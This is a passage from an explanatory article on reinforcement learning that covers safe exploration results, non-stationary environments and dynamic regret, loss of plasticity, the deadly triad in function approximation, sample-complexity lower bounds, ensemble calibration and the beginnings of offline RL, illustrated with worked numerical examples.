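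The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments. On five simulated navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, PIGDreamer met the cost limits by the end of training, with costs close to zero, and earned more reward than SafeDreamer, a similar agent without privileged information. On three of these tasks, its average cost per 1,000-step episode was between 0.43 and 0.83. On a second benchmark, Guard, Huang and colleagues report a 136% improvement in performance, with 28% more training time than SafeDreamer.

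Access to the state did not help every method. On Guard, several other agents with privileged information did worse than SafeDreamer, which had none. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the gap between what those agents used in training and what they could see afterwards. The agent that copied an all-seeing teacher did especially badly, as one would expect from the work on distillation. In PIGDreamer, most of the benefit came from the improved image representation. When the team removed that component but kept the critics' access to the state, the agent did only slightly better than one with no privileged information.

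All of these tests were in simulation, and the costs are those of agents already trained for four million steps. A Lagrangian penalty does not guarantee safety before that point, so a physical robot trained the same way could have collided many times before it became safe.

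## What happens when the environment changes?

Belief tracking works only while the probabilities in the agent's model match the real sensors and dynamics. Suppose the pump alarm ages, so that healthy pumps set it off in 30% of readings instead of 10%. After two alarms the chance of a fault is now 32%, but an agent with the old figures still computes 81%. If it cannot inspect the pump, it will repair the pump when it should have kept it running. An agent in a changing environment has to judge how much of its experience still applies, and often it can only find out by experimenting again.

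### Drift, jumps, cycles and self-inflicted change

The chillers in a cooling plant change gradually as dirt builds up and suddenly when somebody cleans them. Demand for cooling follows daily and seasonal cycles. The agent can also cause change, for example by switching a machine on and off so often that it wears out.

Cyclical changes are the easiest to handle. If the agent's state includes the time of day and the season, the dynamics no longer change. The same approach works for dirt in a chiller, provided that the agent can infer how dirty the chiller is from recent readings. Dirt then counts as part of a hidden state, like the wear on a pump. The agent does not need to forget anything, because what it learned about a dirty chiller last year is useful when the chiller gets dirty again.

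Treating change as a hidden variable doesn't help when that variable takes a value it has never had before. If engineers rewrite the plant's control software, the agent may work out that a new version is running, but it has no experience of how that version behaves. Adding the date to the state would formally restore the Markov property, but the agent would then visit each state only once and could never collect data about it. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that in digital health even the variables themselves can change within a few years, so an old policy may not fit the new state.

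Most of the theory leaves out change that the agent causes. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) assumes that the environment changes independently of the agent's policy. Without this assumption, the usual measure of performance would be too lenient, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the environment as it is at the time. An agent that had ruined a compressor would only have to match the best policy for a plant with a ruined compressor. To give the agent a reason to avoid wear, the designer has to make wear part of the state.

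### Measuring loss against a moving target

Ordinary regret compares the agent with a single best policy. If the best policy changes over time, the natural measure is *dynamic regret*:

$$\text{Dyn-Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \rho^*_t - \mathbb{E}[r_t(s_t,a_t)] \right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward function at step $t$, and $\rho^*_t$ is the highest long-run average reward an agent could earn if the environment stayed as it is at step $t$.

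No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low if everything may change at every step. Theorists therefore limit the total amount of change with *variation budgets*, one for rewards and one for transition probabilities:

$$B_r = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \left| r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a) \right|, \qquad B_p = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \left\lVert p_{t+1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - p_t(\cdot \mid s,a) \right\rVert_1$$

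A sudden fall of 0.5 in the reward for one setting uses 0.5 of the reward budget. A reward that drifts up and down by 0.001 per step uses about 1,000 over a million steps, although each change is too small to notice.

### How much to forget

Suppose an agent is estimating the reward of one setting. Each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value drifts by 0.001 per step. Averaging the last $W$ readings reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{W}$. But the oldest reading is about $W$ steps out of date, so the drift can add an error of up to $0.001W$.

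| Window (steps) | Noise | Staleness, at most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 63 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The total error is lowest with a window of about 63 steps and only slightly higher at 100. If the environment drifted eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and its error would double.

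This calculation assumes one reading per step. An agent that tries the setting only once every ten steps gets ten readings from a window of 100, so the noise rises back to 0.32.

*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) derives a similar rule for choosing among actions whose rewards depend linearly on $d$ features. If the learner knows the variation budget $B$, its window should be about $d^{2/3}(T/B)^{2/3}$ steps. With one feature, a million steps and a budget of 1,000, this again gives 100 steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is 100,000, or 0.1 per step. A learner that does not know the budget can use a window of $(dT)^{2/3}$, here 10,000 steps, but its bound is about ten million, which is ten times the most it could lose if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

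If the drift never slows down, the budget grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the regret of the best algorithm, as Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) note in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* Even when an algorithm knows the budget, its average loss per step can approach zero only if the environment settles down or changes less and less often.

### When a window hides the way out

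A window can be more misleading when an agent has to learn how its actions move it between states. Cheung and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions in each. One action moves the agent to the other state and one leaves it in place, but the two actions swap roles from time to time. By bad luck, the agent nearly always uses whichever action currently leaves it in place.

With a window of 400 steps, the agent's records for the first state show that one action led to the second state once in 101 attempts and that the other action never did in 99. The model estimated from these records suggests that the trip takes about 100 steps, although a single step would have been enough at any moment. Each record is accurate, but the model combines records from different times and doesn't match the environment at any of them.

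Their algorithm guards against this by being more optimistic than usual. It estimates rewards and transition probabilities from the last $W$ steps, puts a margin of error around each estimate, and follows the policy that would be best under the most favourable model within those margins. Ordinary margins are too narrow in the example, so the algorithm widens the margins for the transition probabilities by a fixed amount $\eta$. The wider margins include models in which getting from one state to the other is easier than the pooled data suggest.

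With $S$ states, an average of $A$ actions in each, and known budgets, dynamic regret is at most about

$$D_{\max}\,(B_r + B_p + 1)^{1/4}\, S^{2/3} A^{1/2}\, T^{3/4}$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest number of steps, on average, that the agent ever needs to get from one state to another by the quickest policy. If the budgets are unknown, a second algorithm divides time into blocks, tries different windows and margins, and learns from the rewards which to use. It achieves the same rate. For a cooling plant with $10^{50}$ possible states, though, the factor $S^{2/3}$ alone makes the bound useless.

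### Noticing that something better exists

An agent can keep all its data until it detects a change and then start again, instead of constantly forgetting old data. It can easily detect that its current policy has become worse, because its rewards are lower than it predicted. Detecting that a policy it gave up on long ago has become the best is much harder, because it hardly ever tries that policy.

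Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, handle a changing environment with MASTER, a procedure that runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. Within each block of time, one copy runs for the whole block, and fresh copies start at random moments for shorter periods. When periods overlap, the copy with the shortest one makes the decisions while the others pause. A fresh copy has no memory, so it tries everything again. If it earns clearly more than the maximum estimated earlier, the environment must have changed, and MASTER restarts from scratch. It also restarts if rewards fall well below its predictions.

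Let $L$ be the number of changes plus one and $\Delta$ the total amount of change. In most of the settings they study, MASTER's dynamic regret grows at the rate

$$\min\left\{ \sqrt{LT},\; \Delta^{1/3} T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T} \right\}$$

which is the best possible rate even for an algorithm that knows $L$ and $\Delta$ in advance. The first term is the smaller one when changes are few, and the second when they are frequent but small. With three sudden changes in a million rounds, the first gives a regret of about 2,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. According to Wei and Luo, earlier methods that used a fixed window or restarted at fixed intervals achieved at best $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or about 16,000. For a system that runs without resets, MASTER needs to know $D_{\max}$ to achieve the best rate without knowing how much the environment changes.

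Gerogiannis and colleagues included the constants and proved that neither of MASTER's tests can detect a change in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. At one round every five minutes, a cooling plant would take almost 12,000 years to reach that number. The race car, at 60 commands a second, would have to drive for eight months. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret bound is also higher than the largest possible loss until the run exceeds $4 \times 10^{14}$ rounds.

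More sensitive tests exist for simple cases. Gerogiannis and colleagues simulated choices among a few actions whose rewards changed abruptly at unknown times. Methods that used *quickest change detection*, statistical tests designed to signal a change with as little delay as possible, consistently outperformed both MASTER and random restarts. The simulated problem had only one state, and the environment stayed constant between changes.

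### Renewed exploration, renewed risk

In a fixed environment, an agent can stop testing an action once it is confident that the action is bad. If the environment changes, old test results may no longer hold, so the agent has to keep retesting to stay confident. Suppose an agent learns only from its last 100 steps and retests an abandoned action once every 100 steps. Over a million steps, it tests the action 10,000 times. If each test has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of causing such harm at least once is about 39%.

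The regret guarantees avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps. Cheung and colleagues assume that at every moment some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, and episodic versions of MASTER rely on resets. In the two-button example, restarting learning could be fatal if the agent tossed a coin again. Always pressing the safe button wouldn't work either if the buttons could swap roles without warning.

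A change can also invalidate evidence of safety. The SafeMDP algorithm used on the simulated Mars rover treats each state's safety value as fixed, so it gives old readings the same weight as new ones. If safety could fall by 0.001 per step, a state whose lower bound was 0.5 above the threshold could become unsafe 500 steps after the last reading. The agent would have to return and measure it again before then, and it would need to know the maximum rate of change in advance. Regular measurements would still not protect it from a sudden drop in safety. Exploration in health apps carries another risk, because a badly timed notification may lead somebody to delete the app.

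### Preparing for the worst

A *robust MDP* avoids renewed exploration by preparing in advance for a range of possible dynamics. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of transition probabilities for each state and action, and the agent plans as if the worst of them always applied:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \right]$$

The policy needs no change detector, because its worst-case guarantee covers every change within the set.

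Robustness makes an agent more cautious, which can lower its average performance. Suppose an aggressive chiller setting saves 10 units of energy when the chiller is clean but wastes 20 when it is dirty, while a cautious setting saves 4 in either case. A robust agent always picks the cautious setting. If the chiller is dirty 10% of the time, the aggressive setting would save 7 units on average, so the robust agent saves 3 fewer units than it could. An agent that could always observe the chiller's condition could switch between the two settings and save 9.4 units on average.

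A wider set makes the policy more cautious, but a narrower one is more likely to exclude the real environment, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. The formula adds to the caution by letting the worst case differ from one state to the next, even if no single fault could produce all those cases together. Some safe exploration methods shrink the set as data come in, which reduces caution in a fixed environment. In a changing environment, the agent could discard a model that later becomes correct.

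### The cost of updating a solution

Even if an agent knows exactly what has changed, it still has to work out how to respond. A small change can affect decisions far away, as when a new bridge alters the best route from almost every house in a town. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) asked whether an agent could at least keep its estimate of the best achievable return up to date with little computation. In their setting, each change moves some probability from one next state to another, for a single action in a single state. They proved that in the worst case, each update takes an average computing time of almost $S \times A \times H$, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$. That is nearly the size of the whole problem, so they suggested that starting again may be better than updating.

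Their proof depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which says that for logic puzzles like 3SAT but with longer clauses, no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments of the $n$ variables. Chukhin (2026) records in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the October 2026 algorithms that refuted the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis also refuted SETH. The lower bound is therefore unsupported, although nobody has shown that fast updates are possible.

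Replacing SETH with a weaker hypothesis about the same puzzles would not preserve the result. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many lower bounds for exponentially hard problems still hold almost unchanged under an older hypothesis from 1990. But that hypothesis allows algorithms that take $2^{o(n)}$ steps. A proof like Papadimitriou and Peng's that relied on it would rule out only update times that grow more slowly than any fixed power of the number of states.

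A more promising route starts from the problem they used as an intermediate step. Given two collections of sets, the problem is to decide whether some set in the second lies inside a set in the first. A set $C$ lies inside $B$ exactly when it has no element outside $B$, so this is a form of the *orthogonal vectors* problem. Chukhin reports that the conjecture that orthogonal vectors is hard is still open. However, the proof needs a stronger version, in which it is hard even to tell complete containment from a tiny overlap, and somebody would have to derive that version from the conjecture.

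Papadimitriou and Peng show that when the only change is a new action, an agent can update an approximate solution in time that grows polynomially with $H$ and the required accuracy, whatever the number of states. This positive result does not depend on any of the above.

### Networks that stop learning

An agent may detect a change, explore again and collect good data, but still fail to adapt because its neural network has lost the ability to learn. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. It is a central problem in *continual reinforcement learning*, where the agent keeps learning for as long as it runs instead of training once and then following a fixed policy.

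By 2024 the effect was well established. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a study from that year in which Dohare and colleagues found that standard deep networks lost all plasticity within a few million training updates on a sequence of tasks. The survey also describes three mechanisms, which do not always occur together:

- Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for all the data, training no longer changes the unit, and it is effectively dead.
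- The network's weights grow, so an update of the same size changes its behaviour less.
- The features that the network computes become so similar that they carry little separate information.

Early experience can also have too much influence. Many agents store their past steps and train repeatedly on random samples of them. If an agent draws one stored step after each new one, then after 100,000 steps it will have drawn the first step about 12 times on average, but the 50,000th only about 0.7 times. According to the survey, Nikishin and colleagues (2022) identified this *primacy bias*, in which a network overfits to its early experience and learns less from what comes later.

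The simplest remedy is to reset part or all of the network periodically. Unlike a MASTER restart, a reset can keep the stored data, so the network can relearn from them. On a live plant, the network would have to relearn before taking control again, or it would make poor decisions for a while. Dohare and colleagues' *continual backpropagation* is less disruptive because at each update it replaces only units that contribute almost nothing. Other remedies change the network's architecture.

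*Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) resets part of the network to prevent an agent's policy from collapsing. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) looks for ways to preserve plasticity that do not rely on improving a single model. *Forager* (2026) is a lightweight test environment that requires agents to handle both continual learning and partial observability, as most real industrial plants do.

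How abruptly the environment changes also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly switched abruptly between tasks, and shows, in theory and in experiments, that networks can keep their plasticity when change is gradual. Making an abrupt switch gradual, for example by blending the inputs and outputs of the two tasks, greatly reduced the loss of plasticity. This suggests that in a cooling plant, slow fouling may reduce the network's plasticity less than a cleaning or a software update. After such an abrupt change, engineers could mix old and new data while the network retrains.

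## How does function approximation undermine learning in high dimensions?

Resetting a network can restore its ability to learn, but the network may still learn the wrong values. Generalizing to states the agent has never visited can push the network's estimates away from the true values without any visible sign of a problem.

### Why tables run out

Ten sensors with ten levels each give $10^{10}$ (ten billion) states. At one step every five minutes, a cooling plant would need about 95,000 years to visit each one once, and an eleventh sensor would multiply that by ten. Even if each of the real plant's 50 readings could only be high or low, there would still be about $10^{15}$ states. This exponential growth is the *curse of dimensionality*, which the mathematician Richard Bellman pointed out in 1957.

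Function approximation gets round the curse of dimensionality by *generalising*, so one experience changes the estimates for many states. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, applied this idea to Tetris. The board has 200 squares, each full or empty, and there are seven kinds of falling piece, which makes about $10^{61}$ combinations. They described each combination by two features, the height of the wall and the number of holes. A table then needs only 4,221 entries, and all positions with the same height and number of holes improve the same entry.

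When several states share one entry in a value table, they share a value even if their true values differ. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that learning with such a table converges, but if true values within a group differ by up to $e$, the estimates can be wrong by as much as $e/(1-\gamma)$. With the discount factor of 0.9999 that they used for Tetris, this limit is 10,000 times $e$, though they expect errors near it to be rare. Ideally, the table would group states by their optimal values, but the agent is still trying to find those values.

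A *linear model* goes further and estimates a value as a weighted sum of $d$ features, so the agent learns only $d$ weights. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys how many episodes an agent needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. For a table with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the number grows as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$. For a linear model it grows as $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$, with no dependence on the number of states. With ten billion states, ten actions, 100 steps and ten features, the linear model needs a million times fewer episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. Adding a sensor multiplies the number of episodes for the table by ten, whereas the linear model needs only 1.33 times as many when it gains a feature.

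The second formula holds only if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, and the designer must know those features in advance.

### When an estimate feeds on itself

Q-learning *bootstraps*, meaning it updates each value estimate using another estimate, the value of the best next action. An agent could instead wait until the end of the run and learn from the return it received. But returns vary widely from run to run, and in a plant that operates continuously, a run has no natural end.

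Agents also often learn *off-policy*, estimating the value of one policy from another policy's data. This is usually safer, as *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) points out, because a cautious policy can collect the data. Off-policy learning is also hard to avoid in safe exploration, because whenever a shield or a fallback policy overrides the learner, the resulting data don't come from the learner's own policy.

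In their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation the *deadly triad*. Each is useful, but together they can make value estimates grow without limit.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example has two states and no choices. The first state always leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and the reward is always zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The model has one weight $w$, which it multiplies by a feature equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so its value estimates are $w$ and $2w$. Both estimates are exactly correct when $w = 0$.

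Suppose the agent starts with $w = 1$ and updates only at the first state, a variant described by van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = 0.1 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 2w - w) \times 1 = 0.08w$$

The first state leads to one valued at $2w$, so the update raises the first state's estimated value. But the two states share a weight, so this also raises the second state's value, and the target moves further away. The weight grows by 8% per update, reaching about 47 after 50 updates and about 2,200 after 100.

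Removing any one part of the triad stops the growth:

- With a separate table entry for each state, the first state's value would settle at 1.8. That is wrong, because the agent never corrects the second state, but it is stable.
- Without bootstrapping, the agent would learn from the actual return of zero, and the weight would shrink by 10% per update.
- With on-policy data, the agent would also update at the second state, where each update shrinks the weight by 4%. Nine of those for every update at the first state would reduce the weight by about a quarter.

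The third result holds more generally. Murphy notes that this kind of learning converges for linear models when the data come from the policy the agent is evaluating. Updating both states doesn't guarantee convergence if the proportions are wrong. In the original 1996 version of the example, the algorithm refits both states equally each round, but the weight still grows by 8% per round at a discount factor of 0.9.

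### What target networks fix

The most common remedy is a *target network*, a copy of the value network that stays fixed for a while and supplies the next-state values. The agent trains the main network towards these fixed targets, then updates the copy.

In the two-state example, this slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. With a copy fixed at $w = 1$, the target is 1.8, and the main weight almost reaches it after 100 updates. The agent then refreshes the copy, which raises the target to 3.24. The weight now grows by a factor of 1.8 every 100 updates, instead of a factor of 2,200.

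A second remedy addresses a different error, overestimation. The largest of several noisy estimates is probably too high, so always bootstrapping from the maximum inflates the values. *Double Q-learning* reduces this effect by using one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how much such remedies help in practice. They trained variants of the deep Q-network, the agent that learned to play Atari games from images, with 336 combinations of settings on each of 57 games. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted the runs in which an estimate exceeded 100.

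| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with impossible values, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning with a target network | 61% | about 10% |
| Ten steps of real reward before bootstrapping, instead of one | 94% | 21% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | 53% | 67% |
| Strongly favouring surprising data in training | 52% | 77% |

No run diverged without limit. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back to plausible values. The two-state model can behave the same way if it has one more adjustable parameter. Runs with impossible values tended to score worse, although some played well because their estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

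A temporary error of this kind wastes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real plant the agent would be acting on the wrong values. A safety rule based on a learned cost estimate would also be unreliable while that estimate was a thousand times too high or too low.

### Larger value networks

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that larger networks made the problem worse for plain Q-learning, although they played better. They had expected more capacity to help, since a sufficiently flexible network could treat each state almost separately, as a table does.

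Networks have since become much bigger, but this has helped value learning less reliably than other kinds of machine learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widening or deepening a value network often makes it worse, through overfitting, instability and the loss of plasticity discussed in the previous section. Strong penalties on large weights, randomly switching off units during training and removing connections all help, but according to the paper, recent advances have not fully solved the problem when agents train repeatedly on stored data.

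Function approximation can fail for reasons specific to one kind of network. *TQL* (2026) traces the problem in transformers to attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input. As the value network gets larger, its attention collapses onto a handful of inputs. Preventing this collapse let larger transformers use their extra capacity.

The largest value networks avoid much of the triad. *T1* (2026) trains a 122-billion-parameter language model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, alongside a value network of the same size. It uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns mainly from fresh runs of the current policy. Each value target is the full return of the run, so the network does not bootstrap. *EasyPPO* (2026) also keeps training strictly on-policy. It stabilises the value network with changes that include normalising noise, and it achieved the best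 validation results of the methods compared on all three tasks.

Even then, value learning can go badly wrong. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, *T1* measured how much of the variation in returns the value network explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When the value network learned ten times as fast as the policy, the score was −39, so the variance of its errors was 40 times that of the returns. When it learned twenty times as fast, the score rose to 0.11. Both projects also train the value network for a while before updating the policy.

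Scale has therefore made value learning work where new runs are easy to collect and have a clear end. A terminal task can restart at any time, but every on-policy run of a cooling plant takes real time and carries the current policy's risks.

### Good features are not enough

Even a stable algorithm needs enough data. In reinforcement learning with a linear model, the amount can depend on more than the number of features, unlike in ordinary prediction, even when the features can represent the right answer. The proofs concern the number of samples rather than computing time, so they do not rely on conjectures about which problems are hard to compute.

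*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes a tree in which the agent chooses left or right at each level. With 30 levels, there are about 537 million end points, and only one gives a reward. The agent knows the whole tree but not where the reward is. A linear model needs only about 16,000 features to represent every value to within 0.1, because that many dimensions can fit 537 million nearly perpendicular directions. But each failed attempt rules out only one end point, so the agent needs about 268 million attempts for a 50% chance of finding the reward.

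Their theorem covers features that represent the values of every policy with error on the order of $\sqrt{H/d}$ or more. In a second construction, the features represent the optimal policy exactly and with a clear margin, but the agent still needs exponentially many attempts.

The small error matters in the first case, because if the optimal values are exactly linear and nothing is random, an algorithm that Wen and Van Roy published in 2013 makes at most $d$ mistakes. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) shows that this bound no longer holds when there is a little randomness. In the paper's construction, the optimal action values are exactly linear and only the rewards at the last step are random. Even with a simulator that lets it try any action in any state, the agent needs a number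 of trials that is exponential in either the number of features or the length of the episode.

The proof uses a problem in which one good action is hidden among exponentially many. The agent can identify it by trying it by chance, or by detecting a tiny difference in the random rewards at the end. If the difference halved at each of 20 steps, for example, it would shrink to about a millionth of its original size.

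Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, reduced the number of actions needed for the lower bound from exponential to about $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$. The bound on trials is then weaker, at 2 to roughly that power. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 features and 100 steps, ten actions are enough, but the bound is only about 1,000 trials. The bound becomes prohibitive only in much larger problems.

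Learning can be hard even when the best action is clearly better than the rest. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, found that the difficulty depends on whether the agent has a simulator. In their example, each step ends the useful part of the episode with a probability of at least one half, so the useful part reaches step 20 in at most one episode in about 500,000. A simulator avoids this problem because it can start the agent at step 20, which a physical system cannot do.

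| What the features represent | Further conditions | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Values of every policy, approximately | Error of at least order $\sqrt{H/d}$, even with known dynamics | Exponential |
| Optimal policy, exactly | A clear margin, even with known dynamics | Exponential |
| Optimal action values, exactly | No randomness | Polynomial |
| Optimal action values, exactly | Random rewards, at least about $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$ actions, even with a simulator | Exponential |
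| Optimal action values, exactly | Random rewards but deterministic transitions, a fixed number of actions, a simulator | Polynomial |
| Optimal action values, exactly | Clear best action, exponentially many actions, no simulator | Exponential |
| Optimal action values, exactly | Clear best action, with a simulator | Polynomial |
| Values of every policy, exactly | None | Polynomial |

"Exponential" here describes the worst case. The tree gives no reward until the end and no information about where to find it, whereas a cooling plant provides an energy reading every five minutes, and similar settings tend to use similar amounts of energy. Such structure can make learning feasible, but a designer who wants a guarantee has to state the structure as an assumption.

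The known algorithms for learning without a simulator (the last row of the table) were impractical to run. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) solved this computational problem for systems with deterministic transitions, though rewards and starting points can be random. The agent tries unfamiliar actions first and fixes its choice in a state once it has enough data on every action there. From each episode, it keeps only the return that followed the last unfamiliar action. Every later step follows choices it has already fixed, so the data remain on-policy and the agent doesn't need to bootstrap.

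Over $T$ episodes, its regret is at most about $dH^3\sqrt{T}$. With 50 features and 100 steps, this bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 250 billion episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm may learn much faster, but the guarantee has no practical value before then.

### Confidence in places without data

Guarantees like SOOPER's hold only if the model's error margins are right for every state and action. This is a much stronger requirement than being right in most of the states the agent has visited so far.

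A linear model has a formula for its uncertainty. Ke and colleagues treat an action as familiar if

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

where $\phi$ is the action's feature vector, the $\phi_i$ are those of past data and $\lambda$ is a small constant. After 100 readings at a state with feature 1, the uncertainty there is about 0.1. At a state with feature 2, it is about 0.2, even if the agent has never been there. If the true values lie on a straight line, this figure is reliable. If they don't, the error at the second state could be any size and the formula would still give 0.2. Steier warns that applying such bounds to the features of an arbitrary neural network can produce misleading confidence.

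Neural networks have no such formula, so engineers usually rely on how much the networks in an *ensemble* disagree when each starts from different random weights, as in the two race-car studies. An ensemble is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of its 90% intervals contain the true value.

Disagreement within an ensemble measures only the errors that the networks do not share. Suppose a car has always driven slowly enough for its tyres to grip. Every network learns that the car turns when it steers, and all of them may predict that it will also turn at twice the speed, when it would actually skid. Because the networks agree on this dangerous error, SOOPER would add almost no penalty for uncertainty. Its exploration bonus would be just as small, so the agent would have little incentive to test the prediction.

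Ensembles of value networks can also share errors that come from bootstrapping. After 100 updates, three copies of the two-state model with starting weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 estimate the first state's value at about 1,980, 2,200 and 2,420. The average is ten standard deviations from the true value of zero, as it was at the start. An ensemble that learns the dynamics avoids this problem because it trains on observed next states.

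Engineers can widen the margins until they contain, say, 99% of a set of test readings. But test readings from familiar conditions are weak evidence of how well the margins will hold under a *distribution shift*, in which the agent meets states or actions unlike those in its data. A learning agent causes such shifts itself whenever its policy changes.

An agent that looks for actions with low estimated costs also tends to select those whose costs it has underestimated. Suppose it compares 100 unfamiliar actions, and each has an independent 1% chance that its cautious cost estimate is too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too low is 63%, and the agent is especially likely to pick such an action.

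A better test would hold back whole conditions instead of random readings. For the car, engineers could train the ensemble on data from low speeds and count how often its margins contain the true value at higher speeds. A good result would support the margins only for that kind of shift. SOOPER's test with disturbed actions, for example, did not check whether the ensemble can detect unfamiliar dynamics.

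The most important test is also the hardest to run on a real system, because checking whether the margins are right at a speed where the car might skid requires driving it at that speed. As with the two buttons, the information has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, an expert or existing data.

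## How much can an agent learn from recorded data alone?

Operators of plants, hospitals and vehicles already have records of what their controllers did and what happened next. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of such records, with no new interaction. This appears to solve the problem of unsafe exploration, because the new policy takes no action until somebody judges it ready. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained policy and using a partly trained one would be unacceptable. The data in this example are patients' treatment histories, and the *behaviour policy*, the policy that produced the data, is their doctors' judgement.

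The agent cannot discover a good action that appears nowhere in the records. Copying the behaviour policy is also unreliable, even when that policy is an expert's. Suppose a copy errs in 0.1% of recorded situations. In a run of 100 steps it can make about 10 mistakes in the worst case, because one early mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it may err at every remaining step. DAgger would reduce the figure to about 0.1 by having the expert label more situations, but collecting those labels requires running the copy.

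### Ordinary Q-learning on a fixed dataset

Q-learning can in principle run on old data, but its target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, takes the maximum over every action available in $s'$, including actions nobody ever took there. A neural network can only extrapolate the values of those actions from the data it has.

Suppose ten unseen actions are equally good, and the network's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero. The largest estimate will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Q-learning uses this estimate as the value of the next state, so the error spreads to the preceding action and then to earlier states. If this happens at every step, with new errors added to already inflated values, the overestimate levels off at about 152 standard deviations for $\gamma = 0.99$.

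An agent learning only from recorded data can't correct an overestimated value by trying the action and getting less reward than predicted. This is the deadly triad from the previous section, without the new experience that often limits it. Levine and colleagues describe experiments from 2019 in which a standard actor-critic method learned to control a simulated running robot from fixed data. Its actual performance improved at first, then fell sharply as training continued, and adding data generally didn't prevent the fall. Overestimation may also be why D4PG failed on every task in the offline tests by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues.

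Learning from recorded data alone sometimes works. A robot learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, using a form of Q-learning. Ordinary methods can also do well if the behaviour policy chose its actions at random, because the data then contain every action, but controllers in working plants seldom act at random.

### Three ways to be cautious

The most direct remedy keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$:

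$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ Q(s,a) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $D$ measures how far apart the two policies are. One version multiplies the old probability of each action by $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose operators chose the better of two settings 10% of the time, and its estimated value is 1 higher than the other's. Then $\alpha = 0.5$ raises its probability to 45%, and $\alpha = 0.1$ raises it to more than 99.9%. An action whose old probability was zero stays at zero, whatever its estimated value.

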